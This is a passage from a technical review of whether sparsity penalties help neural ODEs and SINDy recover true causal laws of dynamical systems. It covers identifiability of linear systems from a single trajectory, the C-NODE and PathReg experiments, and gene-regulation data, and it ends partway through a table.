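Whether the assumption holds also depends on the time scale. In the drug model, the gut has no arrow to the urine. But suppose both rates $a$ and $b$ are 1 per hour and we want to predict the amounts one hour ahead. About 26 percent of the drug now in the gut will be in the urine by then, so the prediction for urine must use the amount in the gut. Sun et al. and Bellot et al. give this as a reason to model rates of change instead of steps between measurements, since a step can make an indirect influence look direct.

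Whether a law is sparse also depends on which variables we choose to describe it. Take two quantities that decay independently, one twice as fast as the other:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -u, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -2v$$

The graph has two arrows. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new variables are $x = (u - v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $y = (u + v)/\sqrt{2}$. The same system becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}$$

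and all four arrows are present.

The sparse version may not be the one that describes the mechanism. The second system could be two identical water tanks with levels $x$ and $y$. Each leaks at rate 1, and a pipe between them carries water from the fuller tank to the emptier one at rate 0.5. Then $u$ is proportional to the total amount of water and $v$ to the difference between the levels. An engineer who wants to know what happens to one tank when the other is kept full needs the equations in $x$ and $y$, where two coefficients of 0.5 couple the tanks. If we train a network on the tank levels, a sparsity penalty pushes these coefficients towards zero, which amounts to removing the pipe. If both tanks start at the same level, no water flows through the pipe, so a law without it fits the recording exactly.

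Lemhadri and colleagues assume that the right variables are already available. Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, work with images, from which the variables must first be extracted. Existing methods can do this, but each variable they extract is an unknown transformation of the true one. Trenta and colleagues show that the equations for the extracted variables are generally not sparse, and they train a second network to transform each variable so that the equations become simpler.

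Transforming each variable separately can change the number of terms in an equation, and whether a variable affects its own rate. In the predator–prey model, if we use the logarithms $\alpha = \ln A$ and $\beta = \ln B$, the equations become

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = k_1 - k_2 e^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = k_2 e^{\alpha} - k_3$$

Neither variable affects its own rate of change any more, so the graph has two arrows instead of four. A smooth, reversible transformation of each variable separately cannot add or remove an arrow between two different variables, but a transformation that mixes variables can, as in the tank example.

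## Weight and feature sparsity compared by experiment

Most of the direct evidence on whether these penalties make a network learn the true law comes from the group that developed C-NODE and PathReg. Aliee and colleagues introduced and tested C-NODE in a 2021 paper, which they revised in 2025. In 2022, Aliee and colleagues compared six models: a plain neural ODE, L0 gates, C-NODE, PathReg, LassoNet and the group lasso. They concluded that weight sparsity improves generalisation when the data are noisy or irregularly spaced in time but does not remove false dependencies, and that feature sparsity helps to recover a sparse law.

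### Recovering the graph of a linear system

For the C-NODE paper, Aliee and colleagues simulated linear systems in which each variable's acceleration is a weighted sum of the positions and velocities of all the variables:

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = W_1 \frac{dx}{dt} + W_2 x$$

They drew the true matrices at random and trained C-NODE on a single trajectory. With three variables, every learned coefficient was within 0.018 of the true one. For systems of 10, 20 and 50 variables, with at most 200 recorded times, they scored the learned graph, which had an arrow wherever a learned coefficient exceeded 0.05 in absolute value. They also added random measurement error and deleted some of the recorded times. In the table, noise is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and a correct entry is a possible arrow that C-NODE rightly included or left out.

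| Variables | Noise | Correct entries | True arrows found | Absent arrows left out | Correct entries with 70% of times deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On clean data, C-NODE recovered the smallest graph almost perfectly. With noise and most of the time points missing, its graph for 10 variables was no better than random guessing.

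The scores for 50 variables look steadier, but mostly because few of the possible arrows exist. If each wrong entry counts as one error, the rates in the table imply that roughly one possible arrow in eight is real. A learner that returned no arrows at all would then get about 88 percent of the entries right, compared with 90 percent for C-NODE. C-NODE is still much more useful than an empty graph, since it found 71 percent of the true arrows, but more than two in five of the arrows it returned were false. (These estimates are rough. The 0.78 for 10 noisy variables lies above both of the rates it should fall between, possibly because the 2021 version counts a reversed arrow as one error instead of two.)

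The most informative comparison is between C-NODE and the same network trained without the penalty. In the revised paper, Aliee and colleagues report that the plain network forecast about as well as C-NODE but recovered clearly worse graphs. They suggest that it reproduced the trajectory with a false law whose graph has too many arrows. This changed their conclusion from 2021, when they wrote that unidentifiability was not "a serious obstacle" in their experiments. The revision says that the problem does affect plain neural ODEs. A theoretical paper by Casolo and colleagues, covered in the next section, argues that sparse linear systems are especially prone to unidentifiability.

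Part of C-NODE's advantage may come from how the graph is scored. A plain network usually has many small coefficients that should be zero, and C-NODE's penalty pushes them below the threshold of 0.05. This improves the graph even if they hardly affected the predictions. The penalty strength also matters. Aliee and colleagues used 0.01 for 10 and 20 variables and 0.1 for 50. A researcher who does not know the true graph has no direct way to check such a choice.

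They also tested a spiral system of two variables, whose rates of change depend on the cubes of both. As the noise rose from 0.05 to 0.3, the mean squared error of the learned coefficients rose from 0.01 to 0.31, but the learned graph stayed correct. The correct graph is weak evidence, however, because each variable influences itself and the other, so the true graph has all four possible arrows. A network with no penalty would normally return that graph too.

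### Six models on one small system

For the 2022 comparison, Aliee and colleagues used a single trajectory of this system:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ddot{x}_0 &= -1.5x_0 - 0.5\dot{x}_0 \\
\ddot{x}_1 &= -2.7x_1 - \dot{x}_1 \\
\ddot{x}_2 &= -2x_2 - \dot{x}_0 - \dot{x}_1 - 0.1\dot{x}_2
\end{aligned}$$

One dot marks a velocity, and two dots mark an acceleration. The first two variables oscillate independently, and both influence the third. The table gives the mean squared errors in units of 0.0001.

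| Model | Error on the training stretch | Error at later times | Feature sparsity | Weight sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 1.3 | 32 | 47.9% | 11.1% |
| L0 gates | 190 | 330 | 0% | 49.6% |
| C-NODE | 0.66 | 4.1 | 75.5% | 16.7% |
| PathReg | 0.63 | 3.9 | 75.5% | 35.2% |
| LassoNet | 84 | 400 | 0% | 0% |
| Group lasso | 0.88 | 15 | 61.1% | 6.0% |

The L0 model, which lost half its weights but none of its dependencies, did not fit the training data. Its training error was about 150 times that of the plain network, and its forecasts of later times were ten times worse. It is therefore not an example of a model that forecasts well despite having the wrong structure. In this experiment, weight sparsity on its own made generalisation worse.

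The plain network fitted the training period well, with a typical error of about 0.01 on variables that start between 0.4 and 1.8, but it learned the wrong coefficients. Only C-NODE and PathReg learned the true ones. The plain network's mistake did show up in forecasts of later times, where its error was eight times PathReg's.

The plain network's mistake probably did not arise because several laws fitted the data exactly. Each of the three oscillators has its own frequency and decay rate, and the starting state sets all of them in motion, so an exact recording fits only one linear law, as the next section explains. The plain network's law must therefore have fitted slightly worse than the true one, and training stopped before the difference mattered. The penalty seems to have helped by steering training towards the right law among many that fitted almost equally well.

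The feature sparsity column is hard to interpret. Each of the three accelerations could depend on three positions and three velocities, which makes 18 possible dependencies. The true equations use eight, so a perfect model should have a feature sparsity of 56 percent. C-NODE and PathReg have 75.5 percent, which would leave only four or five dependencies, too few for the law they reportedly learned. The plain network's 47.9 percent is also odd, since plain networks scored zero on both of the study's real datasets. The column may count something besides these 18 dependencies, so the learned coefficients are better evidence.

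The results for two of the other models also call for caution. Aliee and colleagues write that LassoNet fitted the data well, but its training error was 65 times the plain network's. They also note that the group lasso comparison is not entirely fair, because Bellot and colleagues designed their method for first-order equations. Aliee and colleagues applied it here by feeding the initial velocities to the network as extra inputs, so its learned matrix does not correspond directly to the true coefficients. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the group lasso would perform on first-order equations. The table also gives one value per model, without showing how much the results vary between training runs.

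### Predicting interventions

Aliee and colleagues also tested whether C-NODE, trained only on undisturbed recordings, could predict the effects of interventions. In the three-variable linear system, they multiplied one coefficient by eight, as a rise in temperature might speed up a chemical reaction, and separately held one variable at 0.4. C-NODE's predictions closely followed the true trajectories in both cases, and it correctly predicted no change in a variable that did not depend on the one they had altered.

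Aliee and colleagues held each population in the predator–prey system at 1 in turn, which makes the other grow or shrink exponentially. C-NODE predicted the right direction both times, but its predictions drifted from the true values. They attribute the drift to small errors in the learned law, which exponential growth amplifies.

These tests show that C-NODE can learn a law that predicts interventions, but they don't show that the sparsity penalty is the reason. Aliee and colleagues report predictions only for C-NODE, so we cannot tell whether a plain neural ODE would have done as well. In the predator–prey system, the penalty can do little to improve the graph, because all four possible arrows are real.

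The shape of the predator–prey predictions is also weak evidence that C-NODE learned the true law. When one population is fixed, the law for the other is $dy/dt = cy$ for some constant $c$, so that population grows or decays exponentially. C-NODE used ReLU units, and the output of a ReLU network is a linear function of its input far from the training data. Such a network therefore tends to predict exponential growth or decay outside the range of populations it trained on, whether or not it has learned the law. The sign and size of $c$ are more informative, and the predictions got the sign right but not the exact size.

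In the linear model, C-NODE learns a matrix whose entries correspond to those of the true system, so a researcher can test it by multiplying a learned entry by eight. A nonlinear network has no single number that represents a reaction rate, so the same test would need a different kind of model.

### Human movement

The 2022 study also used recordings of people walking, waving and playing golf. Each recording tracks 31 points on the body in three dimensions, which gives 93 variables. Aliee and colleagues trained each model on 100 frames per movement and tested it on other recordings of walking and golf. The table gives errors in units of 0.0001. It omits the group lasso, which could not handle this many variables.

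| Model | Error on new walking | Error on new golf | Feature sparsity | Weight sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 24 | 45 | 0% | 0% |
| L0 gates | 23 | 31 | 8% | 17% |
| C-NODE | 27 | 28 | 25% | 56% |
| PathReg | 20 | 27 | 71% | 84% |
| LassoNet | 85 | 4.8 | 57% | 57% |

Aliee and colleagues write that PathReg had the lowest errors, but LassoNet's error was more than five times lower than PathReg's on golf and four times higher on walking. LassoNet's sparsity also varied across movements, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. The differences among the other four models are mostly small, and some are much smaller than the spread between runs. For example, the plain network's golf error was 45 with a spread of 200.

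The table does show that most of the possible dependencies are unnecessary for forecasting, because PathReg removed 71 percent of them and forecast at least as well as the plain network. We therefore cannot tell from the forecasts which dependencies are real.

Aliee and colleagues checked whether the remaining links made anatomical sense. In the recording of a person waving their left hand, PathReg kept only links between points on the left arm. In the golf recording, it linked the two arms and mostly left out the legs. C-NODE's links also looked sensible, while the L0 model and the plain network kept links all over the body.

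Sensible links are weak evidence here, because a leg that hardly moves provides almost no information about whether it influences the arm. Removing its links does not reduce accuracy, even if moving the leg would change how the arm moves. Bones also hold neighbouring joints at fixed distances, so many coordinates change together and can stand in for one another, as $x$ and $y$ did in the decay example. There may also be no true law in these variables to recover, because nerves and muscles drive the movement and the recordings contain neither. Two people with the same posture and velocity can therefore accelerate differently.

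### Blood cells from other donors

The study's largest test used gene activity in human bone marrow, where stem cells develop into several kinds of blood cell. The data come in five batches from four donors and three laboratories. Aliee and colleagues trained each model on 529 genes from one batch and tested it on the other four. This is harder than testing on held-out cells from the same batch, because donors and laboratories differ.

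| Model | Error on training batch | Errors on the other four batches | Links removed | "Spurious" links removed | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 0.033 | 0.22 to 1.56 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L0 gates | 0.035 | 0.026 to 0.075 | 79.6% | 81.5% | 84.3% |
| C-NODE | 0.033 | 0.025 to 0.079 | 28.8% | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| PathReg | 0.035 | 0.025 to 0.072 | 88.4% | 89.5% | 81.1% |
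| LassoNet | 0.051 | 0.030 to 0.081 | 32.7% | 33.6% | 67.1% |

This is the best evidence that sparsity penalties improve generalisation. The plain network fitted the training batch as well as any other model, but its errors on the other batches were roughly 7 to 40 times larger than those of the penalised models. It also varied widely between runs. All four penalties largely fixed the problem, and L0 gates did almost as well as PathReg.

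It is less clear that sparsity itself was responsible. C-NODE removed only 29 percent of the links and matched PathReg, which removed 88 percent. All the penalties limit how closely a network can fit the quirks of one batch, but so does weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of the weights that does not make a network sparse. The study did not include weight decay, so it cannot show whether removing links matters. It also did not vary the noise or the spacing of the measurements separately, so the claim that weight sparsity helps specifically under noise or irregular sampling is based on datasets that differ in many other ways.

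L0 gates, which target only weights, removed about 80 percent of the links here, although they removed none in the system of three variables. Removing weights at random would leave almost every input connected to every output, so the gates must have concentrated on particular genes. This is probably because many of the 529 genes hardly change as a cell develops, so they are useless as inputs and the gates can remove all their weights without making the predictions worse.

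The C-NODE results from Aliee and colleagues fit this explanation. On a red blood cell lineage with 529 genes, C-NODE kept links for only 141. Dropping the other 388 genes as inputs would remove 73 percent of all possible links. Excluding genes that do not change is much easier than working out which of several changing genes regulates another.

### Whether the gene links are real

Nobody knows the true network of gene regulation in these cells, so Aliee and colleagues compared against a list of plausible links from 113 transcription factors to 365 target genes. They built the list from data on which stretches of DNA are accessible in each cell type and which DNA patterns each transcription factor binds to. They called links between target genes spurious if the list did not support them, though they acknowledge that this definition is rough.

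By this standard, Aliee and colleagues conclude that PathReg and L0 gates can remove spurious links while the other models fail to. But PathReg removed 89.5 percent of the spurious links and 88.4 percent of all links. The other penalties show the same pattern, with gaps of one to three percentage points. Unless spurious links make up almost all of the total, each method removed spurious and plausible links at nearly the same rate. Deleting 88 percent of the links at random would have removed about 88 percent of the spurious ones.

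The second kind of evidence is agreement with published biology. C-NODE's 141 genes included 22 transcription factors, and Aliee and colleagues report that the literature supports a role for all 22 in red blood cell development. One of them is E2F1, but in the 2022 study they use E2F1 as an example of a spurious gene in the same lineage and count the removal of its links as a success for PathReg and L0 gates. The literature on blood development is large enough to support many different answers, so agreement with it is weak evidence unless someone chooses the list of correct genes in advance.

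A smaller test is more convincing because the biology was already well established. The genes GATA1 and GATA2 regulate the genes for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Aliee and colleagues trained C-NODE on these two genes and five haemoglobin genes in 280 human cells. In the trained model, changes in the haemoglobin genes depended on the GATA genes. A method that relied on correlation would probably have linked the haemoglobin genes to each other, since their activity levels are more similar. The result was less clear in mouse cells, where C-NODE relied mainly on GATA1. Aliee and colleagues suggest that GATA2 may act with a delay that the model cannot represent.

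All the gene results also depend on pseudotime, a substitute for time. Measuring a cell's gene activity destroys the cell, so researchers cannot follow one cell as it develops. Instead, they measure many cells at different stages and order them by how similar their gene activity is. A cell's pseudotime is its place in this order.

Even a perfect model of change in pseudotime can have the wrong graph. Suppose two genes decay independently:

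$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2y$$

Suppose also that pseudotime $\tau$ measures how far the pair $(x, y)$ has moved, which is a simplified version of how such methods order cells. The pair moves at speed $\sqrt{x^2 + 4y^2}$, so

$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = \frac{-x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 4y^2}}$$

Now $y$ appears in the equation for $x$, although neither gene affects the other. The clock produces this false causal link, and no sparsity penalty can distinguish it from a real one.

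Hossain, Fanfani and colleagues (2024) argue in *Biologically informed NeuralODEs for genome-wide regulatory dynamics* that reliable causal inference requires true time-course data. They found that many neural ODEs fit the same gene data, and that most capture correlations between genes without necessarily reflecting which genes regulate which. Their method, PHOENIX, therefore adds a second term to the training loss that favours models consistent with prior knowledge of where transcription factors bind.

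### Later comparisons

Aliee, Richter and colleagues have published the code for their 2022 study in the *PathReg* repository. An independent group, Hossain, Fischer and colleagues, has since compared the methods on different data. *Pruning neural network models for gene regulatory dynamics using data and domain knowledge* (2024) tests pruning methods on simulated gene data for which the true network is known. General pruning methods had difficulty recovering that network, and the group judges that C-NODE and PathReg do not produce models sparse enough to capture the relevant biology.

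Each graph was scored by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true arrows found and the share of absent arrows left out. An empty graph scores only 0.5 on this measure, so leaving out every arrow no longer earns a high score, as it could on the 50-variable systems. On clean data from those systems, C-NODE's balanced accuracy would be 0.82.

Their own method, DASH, uses prior knowledge to decide which weights to prune. In a network with one layer, each weight $w$ has a score

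$$(1-\lambda)\,|w| + \lambda\,|p|$$

where $p$ is the strength of the prior evidence for that link and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the evidence counts. The weights with the lowest scores become zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a weight of 0.2 with strong evidence ($p = 1$) scores 0.6, while a weight of 0.9 with no evidence scores 0.45, so the smaller weight is more likely to survive.

DASH recovered the network much better than the general methods. It used information that C-NODE and PathReg did not have, so this result does not show that its way of pruning is better. The result suggests that the data and a preference for sparsity were not enough to identify the network, and that knowledge from outside the recordings supplied some of what was missing.

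More varied data can also help. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto compared this with removing weights in a damped oscillator, where a known equation governs one variable and a 33-parameter network learns the other. They measured how precisely the data determine each parameter by the width of its confidence interval, as a percentage of the parameter's value. The widest interval was 881 percent with one starting state and 278 percent when they split the same amount of data between two. Removing the parameters that were both close to zero and poorly determined then reduced it to 84 percent with no loss of accuracy.

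They conclude that varied data contributed most of the improvement. Adding a second starting state and then removing parameters each cut the widest interval by a factor of a little over three, so the two steps were about equal in relative terms. But the second reduction is partly automatic, because the removed parameters all had intervals wider than 100 percent. Deleting them lowers the maximum even if the remaining parameters are no better determined than before. The second starting state adds information about how the system behaves in places that the first recording never reached.

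## Linear systems: when one trajectory fixes the law, and what sparsity changes

A linear law has the form $dx/dt = Mx$, where the matrix $M$ has one row for each equation and one column for each input variable. Mathematicians know exactly when one noise-free trajectory determines every coefficient of such a law. A sparse law tends to produce a less informative trajectory, but a learner that considers only sparse laws has fewer wrong ones to choose from.

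### Linear relations among the variables

Suppose $M$ and $M'$ both fit the same trajectory. Then $(M' - M)\,x(t) = 0$ at every time, so each row of $M' - M$ is a list of numbers $w$ with

$$w_1x_1(t) + w_2x_2(t) + \dots + w_nx_n(t) = 0$$

throughout the recording. Conversely, if the variables satisfy such a linear relation, we can add any multiple of $w$ to any row of $M$ without changing the fit. A recording therefore determines $M$ among all matrices exactly when its variables satisfy no linear relation. The two quantities that decay together satisfied $x - y = 0$, which is why infinitely many laws fitted them.

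Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory*, give an example with three variables:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 & -2 \\ 2 & 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the system starts at $(1, 1, 1)$, or anywhere else in the plane $x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 = 0$, both laws keep it in that plane and give the same trajectory. The rows of $M'$ are the rows of $M$ plus $1$, $-2$ and $-1$ times $(1, -2, 1)$. The two matrices have zeros in different places, so we cannot tell from the recording which variables influence which. The single linear relation among the three variables leaves all nine coefficients undetermined.

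Qiu and colleagues also give a formula meant to cover all the matrices that share a trajectory, but it is incomplete. In this example, their formula has one free number, which multiplies the whole of $M' - M$. But we can add a different multiple of $(1, -2, 1)$ to each row of $M$, which gives three free numbers. For example, adding $(1, -2, 1)$ to the first row alone gives a rival law that their formula leaves out.

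### Which starting states determine the law

In 2014, Shelby Stanhope, Jonathan Rubin and David Swigon proved the standard criterion, that a trajectory identifies $M$ among all matrices exactly when its starting state lies in no proper invariant subspace of $M$. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. It is proper if it is smaller than the whole state space, and invariant under $M$ if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it.

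This is equivalent to the condition about linear relations. If a trajectory stays in a proper subspace, its variables satisfy a linear relation, such as the equation of a plane. Conversely, if the variables satisfy a linear relation, the smallest subspace containing the trajectory is proper. That subspace also contains the trajectory's rates of change, so it is invariant. Stanhope (2016), in *Parameter estimation for dynamical systems*, points out that the condition can therefore be tested using only the geometry of the observed trajectory.

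For the two leaking water tanks, the invariant lines are $x = y$ and $x = -y$. Water levels cannot be negative, so a recording determines all four coefficients unless the tanks start at equal levels.

Some laws are unidentifiable from every starting state. To see why, consider a combination of the variables, $u$, that changes as a pure exponential, $u(t) = u_0e^{\lambda t}$. The number $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $M$. Suppose a second, independent combination $v$ has the same eigenvalue, so that $v(t) = v_0e^{\lambda t}$. Then

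$$v_0\,u(t) - u_0\,v(t) = 0$$

at all times, which is a linear relation whatever the values of $u_0$ and $v_0$. (If both are zero, $u = 0$ is itself a relation.) The two decaying quantities are of this kind, so no single trajectory could identify their law.

Such an eigenvalue has two Jordan blocks, and Stanhope and colleagues proved that a law is unidentifiable from every start if and only if its matrix has an eigenvalue of this kind. A repeated eigenvalue with only one block does not prevent identification. In the system $dx/dt = -x + y$, $dy/dt = -y$, the eigenvalue $-1$ occurs twice, but $y$ is proportional to $e^{-t}$ while $x$ also contains a term in $te^{-t}$. The two variables are therefore not proportional unless $y$ starts at zero, so almost any recording identifies the law.

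### Why "almost all" linear systems are identifiable

If the eigenvalues of $M$ are all distinct, $M$ has only finitely many invariant subspaces. With three variables and three real eigenvalues, the proper ones are the origin, three lines and three planes. A starting state chosen at random misses all of them with probability 1. A matrix whose entries are independent random numbers from a continuous distribution also has distinct eigenvalues with probability 1. This is why almost all linear systems are commonly said to be identifiable from a single trajectory.

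The three oscillators in the comparison of six models have distinct eigenvalues and a starting state outside every proper invariant subspace, so only one linear law fits an exact recording of them.

The phrase "almost all" implicitly assumes that the matrix is dense. A random number from a continuous distribution is never exactly zero, so the matrices in this theorem have no absent arrows. Sparse matrices occupy zero volume among all matrices, just as a line occupies zero area in a plane, so the theorem would still be true if every sparse system were unidentifiable. Aliee and colleagues called the sparse case an open problem when they proposed C-NODE.

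### How often random sparse laws are unidentifiable

Casolo and colleagues answered the question for a random model in which each entry of $M$ is zero with probability $p$, independently of the others, and is otherwise drawn from a continuous distribution. They proved that a nonzero eigenvalue almost never repeats, so the only repeated eigenvalue that matters is zero. A combination of variables with eigenvalue zero is a conserved quantity, because $e^{0t} = 1$. A law with two independent conserved quantities is therefore unidentifiable from every starting point.

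In the drug model, the total $G + B + U$ never changes, which is one conserved quantity. Suppose the blood also loses the drug to the bile at rate $c$, and let $W$ be the amount there:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = aG - (b + c)B, \qquad \frac{dU}{dt} = bB, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = cB$$

Now $cU - bW$ is conserved as well. If the urine and bile compartments start empty, it stays zero, so we can add any multiple of it to any equation without changing the trajectory. From any other starting point, some linear combination of the two conserved quantities stays zero.

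Neither $U$ nor $W$ influences anything, so both of their columns in $M$ contain only zeros. Two empty columns always mean at least two conserved quantities, and Casolo and colleagues get a lower bound by calculating how often this happens. A column of $n$ entries is empty with probability $q = p^n$, so at least two are empty with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^n - nq(1 - q)^{n-1}$$

For 10 variables and 80 percent zeros, $q = 0.107$ and the bound is 0.29. Other values follow from the same formula:

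| Variables | Bound at 80% zeros | Bound at 90% zeros | Bound at 95% zeros | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.91 | above 0.99 | 77% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 92% |

The threshold in the last column is $1 - \ln(n)/n$. Casolo and colleagues prove that if the share of zeros is clearly above this level, the probability that a law is unidentifiable from every start goes to 1 as $n$ grows, and if the share is clearly below, the probability goes to 0. At the threshold, each variable influences $\ln n$ variables on average, counting itself, which is 2.3 in a system of 10, 3.9 in a system of 50 and 6.9 in a system of 1,000. We also expect about one empty column there. In their simulations, the share of unidentifiable matrices rose steeply near the threshold. It also rose steeply with sparsity when they excluded matrices with empty columns or rows.

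The result assumes that a variable may have no effect on itself, and many real systems violate this assumption. Drugs break down, water leaks and molecules decay, and each such process puts a nonzero entry on the diagonal of $M$. If every diagonal entry is a separate random number, the eigenvalues are all different with probability 1, however sparse the rest of the matrix is, and a trajectory from almost any starting point identifies the law. With no other entries, the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, and adding random entries elsewhere makes two eigenvalues equal with probability 0. Variables that decay at nearly the same rate would still be hard to separate in practice.

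This matters for the real networks that Casolo and colleagues cite. A reference network for the bacterium *E. coli* has 1,222 genes and lacks about 99.9 percent of its possible arrows, which is above the threshold of 99.4 percent. A network for the poplar tree has 1,690 genes and 9,268 arrows, or 5.5 per gene, which is below the threshold of 7.4. Casolo and colleagues also found several empty columns in the *E. coli* network and in one for yeast. But these networks list only which genes regulate which others, not the decay of each gene's product. In a differential equation for gene activity, a gene that regulates nothing normally still has a decay term, so its column is not empty. The networks are therefore weak evidence that the underlying dynamics are unidentifiable. They are also incomplete and possibly inaccurate, as Casolo and colleagues acknowledge.

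### Starting states that are almost uninformative

A random start lies exactly in an invariant subspace with probability zero, but it can easily lie close to one. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a system of two variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -1.875x + 2.382y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 2.382x - 4.625y$$

One combination of $x$ and $y$ decays at rate 0.5 and another at rate 6. The start $(1, 1)$ contains 0.37 of the fast combination, and the start $(1.72, 1)$ contains only 0.006. Qiu and colleagues simulated 101 measurements from each, with random errors of about 0.01, and estimated the coefficients:

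| Start | Estimated $dx/dt$ | Estimated $dy/dt$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | $-1.58x + 1.93y$ | $1.93x - 3.91y$ |
| $(1.72, 1)$ | $-0.69x + 0.33y$ | $-1.81x + 2.62y$ |

The fitted curves looked reasonable in both cases. But from $(1.72, 1)$, the fast combination was smaller than the measurement error and soon vanished, so the data barely constrained the estimate in that direction. The estimated effect of $y$ on itself was $+2.62$ instead of $-4.625$. With $x$ held at zero, $y$ would decay quickly under the true law but grow exponentially under the estimated one.

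The problem gets worse with more variables, because recovering the whole system depends on the weakest component of the recording. Qiu and colleagues take 100 variables that decay independently, with starting values from a standard normal distribution. The average absolute starting value is 0.8, but the smallest of the 100 averages only 0.012. For a broad class of random symmetric matrices, they prove that the weakest component shrinks towards zero as the number of variables grows. So a large random system can be identifiable with probability 1 and still be practically impossible to recover from noisy data.

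Casolo and colleagues give a bound that makes this precise. Let $V$ be an invariant subspace of $M$, let $M'$ be a matrix that agrees with $M$ on $V$, and let the starting state have length 1 and lie at distance $d$ from $V$. The gap between the two trajectories at time $t$ is then at most

$$C(t)\,\lVert M - M' \rVert\, d$$

where $C(t)$ depends on the two matrices and the time, but not on the starting state. Halving the distance halves the bound. In their simulations, errors in the estimated matrix were larger when the start was closer to an invariant subspace. Shortening the recording usually increased the errors too, except for the closest starts, where they were already at their largest.

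A researcher can look for this problem in the data. Qiu and colleagues compute the matrix with entries

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \int_0^T x_i(t)\,x_j(t)\,dt$$

and prove that the recording identifies the law exactly when $\Sigma$ is invertible. Its condition number, which is large when a matrix is nearly non-invertible, then measures how close the recording comes to satisfying a linear relation. They tested this on noisy simulations of systems with four variables. Given one identifiable and one unidentifiable case, the score ranked them correctly about 95 percent of the time. An earlier score from Stanhope and colleagues, which uses only the first few measurements, did no better than chance. Plots of the recordings showed no obvious difference between the cases.

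Casolo and colleagues write that nobody can assess identifiability purely from data. This seems too pessimistic for a linear law with every variable recorded, since the relations that prevent identification can be detected in the recording. But the data cannot establish that the law is linear, or that the recording includes every relevant variable.

### Tests with SINDy and neural ODEs

A learning algorithm might still choose the true law from the many that fit. Casolo and colleagues tested SINDy and a neural ODE on simulated sparse systems with 3 to 50 variables. They restricted SINDy to linear terms and gave the neural ODE no nonlinear units, so both methods returned a matrix. The neural ODE also had an L1 penalty on its weights.

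To separate unidentifiability from failed training, they kept only the estimates that reproduced the recording almost perfectly (for SINDy, an $R^2$ above 0.99 and a mean squared error below 0.0001). For both methods, the share of entries wrongly estimated as zero or non-zero rose as the true matrix became sparser. This happened even though they chose the neural ODE's penalty strength by comparing the number of zeros in the estimate with the true number, which is impossible when the law is unknown.

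Part of this rise comes from how they scored the matrices, counting any entry above 0.00001 as non-zero. Penalised training seldom brings a coefficient that close to zero, so an estimate with every coefficient right to within 0.001 could have many false arrows, and more of them the sparser the true law. SINDy has the opposite bias because it sets small coefficients to exactly zero. Casolo and colleagues think this explains why it scored well on very sparse systems with few variables, where almost every entry is zero.

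Their tests of starting states are more convincing because they also include the error in the coefficients, which does not depend on a cut-off. That error grew as the starting state approached an invariant subspace. The experiments show that a near-perfect fit and a preference for sparsity do not guarantee the right matrix.

### A sparse truth and a sparse candidate class

Casolo and colleagues call a law identifiable only if no other matrix, dense or sparse, fits the recording. They use this definition because we usually cannot rule out any matrix in advance. Their theorems therefore concern how a sparse true law affects the recording, which explores fewer directions and so fits more matrices. The theorems do not settle what happens if the learner rules out dense matrices, because many of the other matrices that fit may be dense.

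In the extreme case, nothing in the system changes, so every entry of $M$ is zero. This law cannot be identified from any starting point $x_0$, because every matrix with $Mx_0 = 0$ fits the trajectory. But the sparsest such matrix is the zero matrix, which is the true law.

The drug model with bile behaves the same way. If the urine and bile compartments start empty, every law that fits is the true one plus some multiple of $cU - bW$ in each equation. No true equation contains $U$ or $W$, so any nonzero multiple adds two inputs. A learner that picks the fewest inputs that fit each equation therefore recovers all four, although the law is unidentifiable among all matrices.

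### An example where the sparsest law is wrong

Sparsity does not always rescue the true law. Consider four variables that start at $(1, 1, 2, 0)$:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -2x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_3}{dt} = -x_1 - 2x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_4}{dt} = x_1 + x_2$$

The solution is $x_1 = e^{-t}$, $x_2 = e^{-2t}$ and $x_3 = e^{-t} + e^{-2t}$, so $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$ at all times. The fourth variable rises from 0 towards 1.5. The variables satisfy no other linear relation, so the matrices that fit are those in which each row is the true row plus any multiple $c$ of $(1, 1, -1, 0)$. The table shows which of these matrices two kinds of learner would choose.

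| Rate of | True law | All laws that fit | Fewest inputs | Smallest L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $-x_1$ | $(c-1)x_1 + cx_2 - cx_3$ | $-x_1$ | $-x_1$ |
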